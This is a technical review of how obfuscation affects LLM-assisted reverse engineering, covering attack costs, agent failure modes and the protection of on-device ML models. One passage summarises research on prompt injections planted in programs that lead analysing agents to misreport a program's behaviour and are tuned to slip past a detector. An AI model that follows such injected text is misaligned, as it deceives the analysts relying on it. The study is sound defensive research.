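The attack still succeeded on all six versions after hardening. Their combined attack cost rose by half, from $14.14 to $21.24, with individual changes ranging from a small decrease to a 4.5-fold increase. The 4.5-fold increase came from combining flattening with mixed Boolean-arithmetic, which also raised the attack time from 8 minutes to 35. According to the engineers, this combination makes functions enormous, whereas the handlers in a virtualized program (the routines that carry out each private instruction) stay small and easy to read.

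Each figure comes from one run, so most of the smaller differences may be chance. The unprotected program cost 16% less to solve the second time, although it had not changed. Virtualization with mixed Boolean-arithmetic cost less to break than virtualization alone, although there is no obvious reason why an extra layer would help the analyst.

### What a success costs

An attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, a success costs *S* on average and a failure costs *F*, then the expected attack cost per success is

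*S* + *F* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The second term is the average cost of a failure times the number of failures per success. In Elastic's table, the eight successes cost $16.22 in total, an average of $2.03, and the twelve failures cost about $53.20, an average of $4.43. With *p* at 0.4, there are 1.5 failures per success, so the expected attack cost is $2.03 + 1.5 × $4.43, or about $8.68. Dividing the total spending of $69.42 by the eight successes gives the same figure.

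Elastic reports average costs of $2.39 for a success and $4.83 for a failure, which do not match the rows of its table. Using those averages instead gives $9.64. Ten of the twelve failed runs also have only approximate costs, most marked as minimums, and the supervising model's tokens would add to the total if the table leaves them out. The data therefore support no estimate more precise than roughly $9.

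That average covers targets of very different difficulty.

| Protection | Attempts | Solved | Total spent | Attack cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| One transformation | 6 | 4 | $21.29 | $5.32 |
| Two transformations | 6 | 3 | $17.40 | $5.80 |
| Heavy combination | 7 | 0 | $30.30 | No success |
| All | 20 | 8 | $69.42 | $8.68 |

Excluding the unprotected program, the cost is $9.86 per success, about 23 times the cost of solving the unprotected program. Someone who works through a mix of protected programs and accepts whichever ones they can break should expect to pay this much per success. The figure is not the cost of breaking one particular program, and the benchmark gives no cost for a heavy combination of protections.

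Seven failures do not show that the price is high, either. If the model had a one-in-three chance on each heavy combination, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, and at an average of $4.33 per attempt, each success would cost about $13. The results are also compatible with a model that would never succeed.

### From a small program to a real attacker

Elastic capped spending at $10 per program in its project, and the supervising model ended most failed runs well before that. The cost of a failed run therefore depends on when the supervising model stopped it as well as on the strength of the protection. It shows only that the amount spent was not enough to succeed.

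The spending limit also changes the expected cost of an attack. If the analyst had stopped every run at $2, six of the eight successful runs would still have succeeded, at a total cost of $6.37, and the other 14 attempts would have cost $28. Each success would then have cost $5.73 on average instead of $8.68. An analyst can save money by giving up early if it does not matter which programs it breaks, but it has to raise the limit if it needs a particular program.

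Retries help if each new attempt has an independent chance of success, but not if the model fails for the same reason every time. The benchmark did not repeat failed runs, so its results don't show which case applies. Retries clearly helped GPT-6-Astra in the SRE-Bench tests without budget limits. To benefit from retries, though, the attacker also has to recognise the correct answer. A password is easy to check, but a reconstructed algorithm may need hours of testing, which adds to the attack cost.

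The attacker's cost also depends on which model they choose. Quesma's *ghidra decompile vanilla jq* lists the cost of using different LLMs for the same simple task, with a decompiler and an unprotected program. Among the models that always passed, the average cost per attempt ranged from $0.19 for GLM-5 to $0.90 for a version of GPT-5.2, with Opus 4.6 at $0.47. Kimi K2.5 passed only 67% of the time, but it cost $0.11 per attempt, or about $0.16 per success, which is less than any of the models that always passed. An attacker who can check the answers may therefore spend the least by using a cheap model that often fails.

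Prices also tend to fall from one version of a model to the next. On this task, Claude Opus 4.6 was a third cheaper than Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than half the price of Gemini 3 Pro. But the original GPT-5 was cheaper than its specialised successors. Still, a developer whose product will be on sale for five years cannot rely on an attack cost measured in the month of release.

A successful attacker can also share the result, which others can then use without repeating the attack. If 1,000 people use a password that took $8.68 to find, each one's share of the attack cost is less than a cent. De Sutter made a related point about published tools, which spare later attackers the programming.

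Other features of the benchmark make real attacks look easier than they are. The test program was tiny and contained only the cipher, so the model never had to search a large product for the part that mattered. But the model was also banned from running the program, a method that has worked well against hidden code, and this makes attacks look harder than they are. The benchmark doesn't show which bias is larger.

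### Newer measurements on larger programs

SRE-Bench uses much larger programs and gives more recent prices. Spence and colleagues found that protection raised the attack cost per point by a factor of 1.5 for GPT-6-Astra and by up to 35.3 for weaker models. An increase that large does not require much extra spending, because cost per point also rises when the score falls. Protection divided Claude Fable 5.1's average score by nearly 17, so its attack cost per point would have risen by the same factor even if spending had not changed.

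The same protection can have a factor of 1.5 or 35 depending on the analyst. A developer has to plan for the analyst who needs to spend least, so the lowest factor matters most. That analyst may not be available to everyone, since GPT-6-Astra refused many of the public tasks on safety grounds.

Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), which presents the same benchmark under an earlier name, lists the attack cost of individual runs, from about $7 to $137. Vals AI does not name the model, but the scores match those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each program except the firmware, which has no protected versions, comes in eight protected versions and an unprotected one with otherwise identical build options. The runs therefore allow the same calculation as Elastic's table. These four programs show how much the result varies.

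| Program | Attack cost, unprotected | Protected versions fully solved | Total spent on protected versions | Attack cost per full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network program in Go | $31.53 | 7 of 8 | $301.73 | $43 |
| Compressor in C | $33.40 | 4 of 8 | $530.74 | $133 |
| Network program in C | $28.38 | 2 of 8 | $396.95 | $198 |
| Simulated malware in C | $20.36 (5 of 6 tasks) | 0 of 8 | $292.12 | No full solution |

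The same protections multiplied the expected attack cost by 1.4 for one network program and by 7 for the other, which does a similar job but is written in a different programming language. There was only one run per version, so chance could explain part of the gap. But a developer cannot assume that a factor measured on someone else's program applies to her own.

Even the unprotected programs cost around 70 times as much to solve as Elastic's. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models and tasks differ, but it is larger than the effect of any single transformation that Opus 4.6 overcame. A large product's size and unfamiliar code may protect it more than the obfuscator.

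Vals AI observes that spending more on a program does not raise the score, and that the expensive runs are mostly attempts on protected programs that the model never solved. One exception is the most expensive run, which cost $137.19 and fully solved an unprotected compressor. The pattern also comes from comparing different programs, and hard programs attract more spending, so it does not show that a bigger budget would be useless on any one program.

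Attack cost can also be expressed in tokens, which do not change when a provider cuts its prices. Radey and colleagues describe a study of 104 programs and five LLMs that used 100 million to 500 million tokens per model, or roughly one to five million per program. Sellers of protection have begun to advertise such figures. In *The Mythos Era*, Bear (2026), a product manager at Thales, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 gave up looking for vulnerabilities in a program under the company's protection after using 970 times as many tokens as a successful analysis of the unprotected version. Such a ratio means little without a starting price. If the unprotected analysis had cost 43 cents, as in Elastic's test, 970 times as much would be $417.

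### Many targets or one

Elastic is interested in malware, where the roles are reversed because criminals obfuscate their programs and security companies take them apart. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day. If a company ran an agent on all of them at $3.47 each, the average cost of an attempt in Elastic's benchmark, it would pay about $2.5 million a day and leave 60% of the samples unsolved. At the cost of analysing the unprotected program, it would pay about $315,000 a day. Real samples differ from a small password program, and many are near copies of one another, but the example shows how a few dollars per program add up in bulk analysis. Elastic concludes that obfuscation remains a viable defence against automated pipelines that have to keep costs down.

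Its engineers then used Opus 4.6 to build three protections against LLM analysts. The final version of each defeated the model, and the failed attacks cost $9.67, $5.20 and $8.83. The model had broken an earlier version of the third in under 12 minutes for $2.56. Defenders can also pay by the token. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-time cost of $731 and then an average of $1.94 per program.

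The second protection shows that attack cost can be a misleading measure of strength. When the engineers did not tell the model that the program was hiding something, the model noticed nothing and finished sooner, so the protection worked better even though the attack cost less. Elastic thinks the first protection will weaken as agents gain tools for running programs, and that a skilled human limited to static analysis would see through the second within five minutes.

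For an attacker with one valuable target, the attack is worth continuing as long as the expected remaining cost is less than the secret's value, so a $10 limit makes sense only for a secret worth about $10. If a stolen algorithm would save a rival $100,000 in development, a protection that raises the attack cost from 43 cents to $200 would not change the rival's decision. To deter the attack on price alone, the protection would have to raise the cost more than 200,000-fold.

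Such an attacker can also add human labour. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes work on fast16, malware that LLMs misidentified when working alone. With help from Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced analyst did in 8 to 10 hours a job that had taken an expert three weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, wages would fall from $12,000 to between $800 and $1,000. For hard targets, then, wages may still be the larger part of the attack cost, and an estimate that counts only tokens will be too low.

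A deployed model is usually more like a single valuable target than one sample among thousands. Its owner may have spent far more on training than any attack cost measured here, and anyone who obtains a working copy can pass it on. None of these experiments priced an attack on a model, but extrapolating from ordinary programs suggests that a few dollars of extra attack cost could deter someone who scans thousands of apps for models worth copying, but not a competitor who has already chosen one. Against that competitor, the developer may do better to make a successful attack less valuable. De Sutter counts this as part of software protection, which aims both to delay attackers and to limit how far they can exploit a success.

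## Does stealth matter, and where do LLM analysts fail?

Collberg and colleagues introduced stealth in 1998 because a human analyst looks first at code that seems out of place. An LLM is trained on far more code than any person has read, so it quickly recognises common patterns, including common obfuscations. It can also make mistakes when code looks familiar but does something slightly different.

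### What blends in

Kanzaki, Monden and colleagues (2015), in *Pinpointing and Hiding Surprising Fragments in an Obfuscated Program*, scored stealth with a small statistical language model of machine code. They built the model by counting short sequences of instructions in 3,071 Windows programs, which contained about 130 million instructions. An instruction's *surprisal* is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is its probability given the instructions just before it. An instruction with a probability of one in eight scores 3 bits, and rarer ones score more. A fragment's score is the average surprisal of its instructions. A common sequence (copy a value, test it, jump) scores 2.4 bits, while an odd one (add one, do nothing, subtract one) scores 13.

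Kanzaki and colleagues then protected a 33-instruction licence check in five ways and looked for fragments that would be extremely rare in ordinary code. Opaque predicates produced 14 such fragments and encoded arithmetic produced nine. Virtualization produced two in 318 instructions, which the researchers considered too few to be a clear signal. Flattening produced none, although it made the function almost five times as long.

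Flattening is perfectly stealthy by this measure, but most of the LLMs that Tkachenko and colleagues tested in early 2025 needed at most a few hints to undo it. The statistical model covers no more than three instructions at a time, so it cannot detect a dispatcher. An LLM processes the whole function, and its training data probably included the pattern.

Results differ with other statistics. *Code Artificiality* (2015) also reports that flattening has little effect on how artificial a program looks, whereas encrypted code stands out. *Translingual Obfuscation* (2016) compares the overall mix of instructions and finds that programs protected with a product called Code Virtualizer differ clearly from normal ones. Whether virtualization counts as stealthy therefore depends on the product and the statistic. All these scores compare protected code with ordinary code, but they don't measure whether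 an analyst notices the protection.

*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste et al., 2025) examines code that misleads because it looks ordinary. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly predicted the output of 50 short Python functions 84% to 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 9% and 24% when the functions also contained a well-known routine with a small deviation that affected what the program did next. With the same routine in its normal form, accuracy was between 77% and 94%, so the extra code alone did not explain the drop.

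Replacing the routine's names with random strings raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 18.9%, so the models were apparently responding more to the shape of the code than to its names. Bernstein and colleagues contrast their method with conventional obfuscation, which looks unnatural and so invites suspicion. But their models could only read the code, and an analyst who ran the program would have seen the correct output.

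### Twenty-four competition tasks

In capture-the-flag contests, teams take programs apart to find a secret string called a flag. Nishizaka and colleagues collected 24 such tasks from 15 contests held in 2025. That December, they gave the tasks to three agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro. Each agent had up to three attempts per task and needed only one success. The agents could use the internet, but the researchers discarded any run in which an agent opened a published solution.

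ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 tasks. Claude Code solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one, and Codex solved 14 either way. Between them, the five setups solved 21 of the tasks, or 88%.

Nishizaka and colleagues grouped the protections by their effect on the analyst. *Concealment* hides information, for example by keeping code packed until it runs or by quitting when a debugger is present. The agents often got around this. When one program shut down under a debugger, they edited out the check. All five setups failed on another program, which resisted every attempt to debug it and which no human team had solved during the contest.

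*Complication* makes the program's structure harder to understand, as flattening and virtualization do. Eight tasks used a private instruction set, and agents solved six of them by writing their own emulator or disassembler, work that counts as programmer effort in the 1997 resilience rating. Heavy control-flow transformations caused more trouble. On one such program, agents tried symbolic execution, found too many paths to explore, and in some runs kept using it anyway. Only ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved that task, after more than four hours.

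*Misdirection* offers plausible but false cues. One program used a cipher with constants that resembled those of other ciphers, and in several runs the agent settled on the wrong cipher. In the decompiled code of another program, one function appeared to check the input, but the program never ran it. Several agents analysed that function and produced a wrong answer. But only three tasks used misdirection, and every setup solved one of them within 12 minutes.

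The setups failed much more often on tasks that combined effects. On the six tasks with at least two of the three effects, they succeeded in 4 of 30 pairings of setup and task, compared with 75 of 90 on the other 18 tasks. The protections may not explain the whole gap, because the six tasks were also hard for people. At most 5.2% of teams solved any of the six that had a published solve rate. The study also had no unprotected versions of the tasks for comparison.

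Two evaluators read the logs of failed runs and identified four weaknesses. The counts below are totals of the published results for the 41 failed pairings, some of which showed two weaknesses.

| Weakness | What the agent does | Failed pairings | Protection most associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training bias | Assumes that the program follows patterns common in its training data | 7 | Complication |
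| Over-trust | Treats a tool's output or its own guess as fact | 13 | Misdirection |
| Context limits | Loses track of earlier evidence during a long run | 16 | Concealment, by making runs longer |
| Plan persistence | Keeps following a plan that is not working | 26 | Complication and misdirection |

Removing the decompiler left the outcome unchanged for 20 of the 24 tasks. The agents solved three of the other four only without it. In one of these, the decompiled code omitted low-level details that Claude Code needed, and it succeeded once it had to read the machine instructions directly. The agents mostly used decompiled code to navigate the program, so a protection that only defeats decompilers would probably have done little to stop them.

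Tasks that few teams solved were usually hard for the agents too, but there were exceptions in both directions. All five setups solved a program that only 2.1% of teams had solved, which contained a pipe-connecting puzzle disguised as messages between processes. Agents also did well on hidden versions of other known puzzles, such as Nurikabe and Kakuro, probably because they recognised them. Humans did better on a modified runtime for WebAssembly, a standard code format, in which the numbers that stand for instructions had been scrambled. They could consult the original runtime's public source code, while the agents worked from the binary and assumed the standard numbering. Contests often allow LLMs, so the teams' results are not purely human.

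### Where the analysis stops

A failed task does not show how far the agent got. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored each run on eight stages, from identifying the file to producing the flag. It tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 challenges, 27 from the easier picoCTF collection and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF. Software checked the stages that leave a visible trace, and an LLM that was not shown the outcome judged the stages that require understanding. The LLM agreed with a human expert on 88% of those judgements in a sample of 15 runs.

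On the harder collection, solved and unsolved runs diverged in the middle of the process.

| Stage | Reached in solved runs | Reached in unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Map the program's structure | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the control flow | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| State what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |

The failing agents could obtain the code and follow its general structure, but often did not work out what it computed. More resources seldom helped: raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge turned 14% of Opus 4.7's failures into successes, and telling Codex to persist did the same for 10% to 15% of the runs in which it had given up. Benkraouda and colleagues interpret this as a lack of competence rather than resources, but they tested only modest increases, and some SRE-Bench runs cost far more than $5.

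Failed runs also followed the same pattern in all nine models. The agent repeated commands and reread the program, whereas in successful runs it moved on to writing a solver. This resembles the plan persistence in the smaller study. The repetition could be a symptom more than a cause, since an agent that does not understand the code may have nothing better to try.

Some success came from memory. Opus 4.7 reproduced the exact flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF challenges from their descriptions alone. No model did so on NYU-CTF. When the researchers renamed NYU-CTF challenges that a model had already solved, Opus 4.7 lost 8% of its successes, Codex 19% and GPT-5 30%. Rewording the descriptions had a similar or smaller effect. Each model had solved these challenges in a single attempt, so some of the losses may be chance. The agents still solved most of the challenges after these changes, which suggests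 that they were mainly analysing the programs. But scores on public challenges probably overstate how well the same agents would do on a private product.

### Protections designed for LLM readers

Several groups have tried to exploit such weaknesses. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a method meant to make LLMs misread code or refuse to analyse it, using 100 short Python programs and seven models, including GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Refusals and failed tests together reached about 70% for the most affected model and were mostly 40% to 60% for the larger ones. The protected programs ran as fast as the originals.

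The models in that experiment had no tools, and the attacker did not adapt. Rao and colleagues concede that cleaning the code beforehand, or training a model for deobfuscation, may weaken the effect. Their method also relies partly on comments, which a compiler discards, so the figures do not apply to compiled inference code. Qwen2.5-Coder often returned the protected code almost unchanged, and because that code still worked, its score made it appear to resist the protection.

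Tian and colleagues gave their system, AntiAgent, a harder test, but on a different task. AntiAgent transforms JavaScript source code so that agents find fewer security flaws in it. The researchers applied it to 40 real applications averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one known flaw that became public after the models' release. They compared it with a conventional obfuscator and with an adaptation of Bernstein and colleagues' method.

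| Agent and model | Flaws found, unprotected | After conventional obfuscation | After familiar-pattern method | After AntiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1-sol | 62.5% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 100% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1-sol | 87.5% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 35.0% |

AntiAgent cut the number of flaws found by 52% to 61%. It made the applications 11% slower, while the conventional obfuscator more than doubled their running time. AntiAgent's applications also passed all 10,062 of their tests, and all 40 flaws remained exploitable. The other two methods broke some programs and made 3 and 7 of the flaws, respectively, unexploitable, so the table may overstate how well those methods hide flaws.

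Tian and colleagues also tested an attacker that adapts to the defense, but only with Codex. AntiAgent's reduction fell from 52% to 40% when they warned the agent that the code might be defended. The reduction fell to 32% when they also described the kinds of transformation and removed comments and unused code first. They did not test an attacker that trains a model on the transformations or builds a tool to reverse them.

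AntiAgent's results may overstate how well it would protect against reverse engineering. An agent looking for unknown flaws can accept a false reassurance that there are none, because it does not know whether there is anything to find. Someone reverse engineering a product usually knows what they are looking for and can often tell when they have not found it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a program so that the agent analyzing it mistakes the text for instructions or for part of its own conversation. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) tested this with 20 small C programs on an agent connected to the decompiler Ghidra. An injection succeeded if the agent reported that the program did something it does not do. Injections succeeded on all 20 programs against Qwen3-8B, a small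 model, and on 65% against the larger OSS-120B. Changing the format of the injected text lowered these rates to 40% and 50%, respectively.

A simple filter missed every injection in the changed format, but a trained classifier caught all 20 when it examined the text strings in each program. Crawford and McClure then optimised the injections against the classifier. The optimised injections deceived both the classifier and the agent in 13 of the 20 programs, even when the classifier read the decompiled code. Crawford and McClure did not test a leading commercial model, and the injections Elastic tried in its 2026 project failed.

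The risk to the analyst may go beyond a wrong report. Radey and colleagues found that several agent systems let the model run any command, and argue that a crafted program might trick such an agent into running malicious code. They propose this as a research direction and did not build such a program.

### Which weaknesses are likely to last?

Context limits seem to be the weakness most specific to one generation of models. Claude Code had a 200,000-token context window in the competition study, but the strongest models that Doria and colleagues later tested used only a small part of their windows. Very large programs could still exceed those limits.

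Training bias may also be fading, at least for small departures from a standard. Every agent failed on the scrambled WebAssembly runtime in December 2025, but newer models easily solved the lightly modified compressor in SRE-Bench. The two tasks are too different to prove a trend.

The familiar-pattern results show why it is hard to attribute a weakness to a generation of models. The method cut accuracy by more than two thirds in 2025. In the 2026 tests, it reduced the number of flaws found by only 8% for Codex but by 51% for OpenAnt, which ran the same model. The agent software and the task evidently matter as well as the model.

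Benkraouda and colleagues expect the comprehension bottleneck to persist in later models, because it appeared in all nine they tested. Newer models were not always better among the nine. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the challenges, fewer than the older GPT-5 at 55%, but Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.5 by about 11 points. None of the nine was as recent as GPT-6-Astra, which did so well on SRE-Bench, and the bottleneck may have moved since.

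Over-trust is the failure with the most recent evidence. AntiAgent's false cues still misled Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, and Quarkslab's agents stopped at answers that only looked right. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but a protection that leaves them no reliable way to check an answer could stay useful longer than one that depends on a particular model's tendencies.

### Why the 1997 measures miss them

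Potency counts the conditions and operands in a decoy function, but a convincing decoy scores no higher than an obvious one of the same size. A misleading constant may leave every complexity score unchanged. Such tricks would often score low on resilience, because a simple tool can delete a function that never runs. That rating assumes the analyst suspects the function and uses the tool. Cost covers only the protected program's overhead.

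Stealth comes closest to measuring whether the analyst draws a false conclusion about the program, but it concerns whether protected code stands out from its surroundings, and a decoy has to attract attention to work. Nagra and Collberg's later, detector-based version of stealth does not score false conclusions either. De Sutter's concealment criterion is broader but has no numerical scale.

If these results on ordinary programs carry over to inference code, false cues there might lead an agent to describe the wrong architecture or pre-processing. An attacker who can run the original app could usually catch such an error by comparing outputs.

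## What do the measures predict for inference code?

Inference code, the software that loads a model and computes its outputs, differs from the programs in most obfuscation experiments. It consists largely of standard operations from public frameworks, so an analyst often knows in advance what to look for. It also spends most of its running time in a few loops that an obfuscator must not slow down.

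### A program made of familiar parts

A neural network is a chain of operators, such as convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image, and pooling, which shrinks the result. Networks repeat a few kinds of operator many times. The ten mobile models used in *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) have 510 layers between them but only 50 type names. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needed fewer than 30 basic operators, plus some combinations of them, to cover the validated vision models in a large public collection.

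The shapes of the data also give operators away. If a convolution receives an image *I* values high, its output height is

*O* = ⌊(*I* + 2*P* − *K*) / *S*⌋ + 1

where *K* is the height of the sliding window, *S* the step between positions, *P* the padding at each edge, and the brackets mean rounding down. A window of 7 with a step of 2 and padding of 3 turns a height of 224 into 112. The shapes in a program therefore rule out many operators and settings before anyone reads the arithmetic.

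Most programs take different branches for different inputs, but in the networks that Li and colleagues studied, any valid input runs every operator. Fake branches that never run may mislead someone who only reads the code, but they probably offer little protection once an analyst can run the model.

Potency takes none of this into account. A convolution is a set of loops nested several levels deep, so it has a high nesting score before anyone obfuscates it, even though it is one of the best-known routines in computing. Li and colleagues tried to tell operators apart by the proportions of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in each operator's code, but the types overlapped heavily. They concluded that recognising an operator requires understanding what its code means. Halstead's program length also counts operations without regard to meaning, so it is unlikely to measure how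 recognisable an operator is.

### Where the overhead falls

Collberg and colleagues rated cost on the assumption that an obfuscator inserts its code at the outermost level of a program. In a neural network, code inserted at the innermost level can add far more running time. For example, a convolution that uses 3 × 3 windows on 64 channels of data and produces 64 channels of 112 × 112 values needs 112 × 112 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 64 multiplications, or about 462 million. An opaque predicate runs once if it is placed before the loops but 462 million times if it is placed in the innermost loop, which adds almost half a second at one nanosecond per run. For comparison, *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) reports about 27 milliseconds for a complete run of MobileNet, a small image classifier, on a Xiaomi phone.

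A developer can avoid most of this overhead by obfuscating only code that runs once per layer or once per run, such as the code that reads the model and connects its operators. But this leaves the most revealing code exposed, because the arithmetic that identifies an operator is in the inner loop. Li and colleagues expect that ordinary obfuscation could defeat their own analysis, but warn that control-flow obfuscation may slow inference and that deep-learning compilers do not directly support it.

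### Recovering a compiled model

Deep learning compilers such as TVM and GLOW turn a model into a standalone program in which each operator becomes a machine-code function. Developers use them mainly for speed, but compilation also makes a model harder to read. Since 2022, several research groups have built decompilers that turn these programs back into ordinary models. The table combines descriptions from Li and colleagues, Tsiatsikas and colleagues, and the BTD paper.

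| Decompiler | Year | What it handles | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 2022 | Several processor types, but not optimised programs | Tested on three small models |
| BTD | 2022 | Optimised programs for x86 processors | Full models with nearly identical parameters |
| REDLC | 2024 | TVM programs | 99% accuracy in recovering 18 models |
| REOM | 2024 | TensorFlow Lite (TFLite) model files | Converted 92.6% of 244 real-world models |
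| NeuroScope | 2025 | Several processor types, but not optimised programs | Supports 12 kinds of operator |
| NeuroDeX | 2025 | Optimised TVM and GLOW programs, two processor types | Identified 99.22% of TVM and 97.62% of GLOW operators |

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) showed that the models BTD recovered could be recompiled into programs that behaved identically. But BTD depends on a classifier trained separately for each compiler version. Li and colleagues retested BTD and found that 57.9% of its TVM training data also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained the classifiers, BTD identified on average between 55% and 80% of operators, depending on the compiler and its settings, but only 3% in one version of MobileNet.

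NeuroDeX replaces those classifiers with GPT-4o, which reads an operator's decompiled code and picks its type from a list of candidates. The rest of the system runs the program and observes its memory. On the programs used for the timing comparison, NeuroDeX identified the operators and their settings in about 40 seconds to five minutes. BTD took 2.8 to 12.8 times as long on average, depending on the compiler settings. In terms of the 1997 resilience measure, the LLM reduced programmer effort, because nobody had to train a new classifier for each compiler version. The researchers still wrote about 9,000 lines of code around the LLM.

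NeuroDeX uses the data shapes visible in TVM programs to shorten the list of candidate operators, but in GLOW programs the LLM has to choose from all the operators. On three models, the small GPT-4o mini identified 98% to 100% of operators in unoptimised TVM programs but only 31% to 37% in GLOW programs. The stronger GPT-4.1 identified at least 97% in both. The two compilers differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that a weak LLM can identify operators well when the shapes are visible, and that a strong one depends on them less.

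Some errors remained, and people had to correct some of them. In one case the LLM gave a window size of 17 where the code multiplied by 1/169, which averages a 13 × 13 window. Li and colleagues report that after they fixed such mistakes, every model recovered from an ordinary program matched the original. Recovery was much less exact for eight quantized programs, in which the compiler stores weights as whole numbers to save memory. The models recovered from these programs gave the same top answer as the originals 72% of the time on average, and 26.4% in the worst case. Developers use quantization to make models smaller and faster, but it hindered NeuroDeX more than any other feature in the tests.

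All 96 programs contained vision models, and none was obfuscated. Language models have more complicated connections between operators, and Li and colleagues knew of no mature way to compile them into standalone programs. The results show that compilation alone does not hide a vision model's operators or architecture, but they do not measure the effect of any obfuscating transformation.

### Disguising the operators

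Mingyi Zhou and collaborators have published three protections for models on phones and other small devices. The earliest, ModelObfuscator, changes both the TFLite model file and the library that runs it. It gives each layer a random name, moves the layer's parameters from the file into the library, and reports false data shapes. It also adds connections and layers that don't affect the output.

Zhou and colleagues tested ModelObfuscator against three programs that convert models to other formats, a tool that parses the model file directly, and Smart App Attack, which looks for a similar public model. Each of these five methods succeeded on eight to ten of the ten models without protection and on none with the full protection.

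That result is less impressive when the changes are tested individually. Any one of the five, even renaming, stopped the converters and the parser. Those tools expect a standard file, so their failure shows that they don't support the new format, not that it is hard to understand. Smart App Attack was a more demanding test. Hiding the parameters cut its successes from eight to two, but none of the other changes reduced them when used alone.

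Models obfuscated with ModelObfuscator produced the same outputs as the originals and took only about 1% longer to run. Memory use rose by about 20%, and the model and library together grew by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes, mainly because every renamed layer needed its own code in the library. Zhou and colleagues measured overhead thoroughly but tested resilience only against existing tools. They relied on the "significant manual effort" of reverse engineering the compiled library to protect against anyone willing to build a new tool.

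A year later, some of the same researchers built that tool. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DLModelExplorer, which observes a protected model as it runs. The library must restore the correct information to compute the right answer, so the tool did not have to make sense of the whole library. On the ten models, it distinguished genuine operators from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy and identified the function of 98.39% of the renamed operators. It also extracted nearly all the weights. The process took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

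The recovered names are a good test of the rating of name scrambling as one-way. An operator is named after the standard calculation it performs, so an analyst can recover the name from its behaviour alone, whereas a variable in ordinary software could have had almost any name. Renaming should therefore be less resilient in inference code than in most other programs.

Timing can also reveal a network's architecture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that infers it from how long the network's operators take on a phone's graphics processor. The attack was 97.2% accurate even when the operator names were obfuscated.

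DynaMO is the group's response to DLModelExplorer. It builds on ModelObfuscator but also disguises the numbers that pass between operators. For example, it can halve one operator's output and double a later operator's result, which leaves the final answer unchanged but makes the values between them half what they should be. DynaMO chooses these pairs of operators at random and can include fake layers in them, which then contribute to the answer.

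Against DynaMO, DLModelExplorer identified the function of 57.60% of operators and extracted 52.52% of the weights. It recognised only 0.5% of the fake operators because it classified almost all operators as genuine. The average similarity between the recovered and original structures fell from 0.98 to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match.

Zhou and colleagues did not calculate potency, but it would not have shown this improvement. The ten models average 51 layers, so if the complexity score is the number of layers, adding 30 fake ones gives a potency of about 0.6 under either protection. Yet the same tool found almost all the fake layers under one protection and almost none under the other. Like the 1997 example of the predicate "5 equals 2", this comparison shows that potency does not measure how well an obfuscation resists a tool.

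Resilience describes the difference better. DLModelExplorer needs at most two runs of the model per layer, so its effort grows in proportion to the network's size, which puts it in the easier, polynomial-time column of the 1997 matrix. DynaMO links changes across several functions, and the matrix rates a transformation of that scope as at least strong. However, that rating is an inference from the definition. The published test uses a tool built to defeat DynaMO's predecessor, ModelObfuscator, which also looked strong until that tool was written. Zhou and colleagues do not report trying a version of the tool adapted to DynaMO.

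Zhou and colleagues call DynaMO's overhead negligible, mostly by comparison with ModelObfuscator. In their tests, protected models took about 4% longer to run than unprotected ones on a desktop processor and 1% longer on a phone, and used 28% more memory. Rounding in DynaMO also changes the outputs by about one part in seven million. These effects are small because DynaMO adds simple steps between operators and doesn't change the inner loops.

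### Removing the model file

CustomDLCoder, described in *Model-less Is the Best Model*, extracts the TFLite code that a particular model needs and generates a C++ program that runs only that model. The app then contains no model file or general-purpose library. Zhou and colleagues converted 11 models, including GPT-2, and the generated programs gave exactly the same outputs as the originals.

An existing tool that searches apps for keywords and file types associated with models found the model in all 11 unprotected apps and in all 11 protected by ModelObfuscator, but in none that used CustomDLCoder. The parser and Smart App Attack also failed. The format converters did not apply, since there was no file to convert.

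The keyword search is in effect a test of stealth. By Nagra and Collberg's later definition, a detector that misses every model gives the highest possible score, but that score applies only to that detector. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a generated program uses the processor in the same pattern as the original, so a detector based on behaviour might still find it. They also did not try DnD or BTD, which were designed for models compiled into programs.

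CustomDLCoder also made the models faster and smaller. Average running time on the phone fell from 117.4 to 88.9 milliseconds because the program no longer has to read and prepare a model file. The best rating on the 1997 cost scale is "free", so the scale has no rating for a protection that makes a program faster or smaller.

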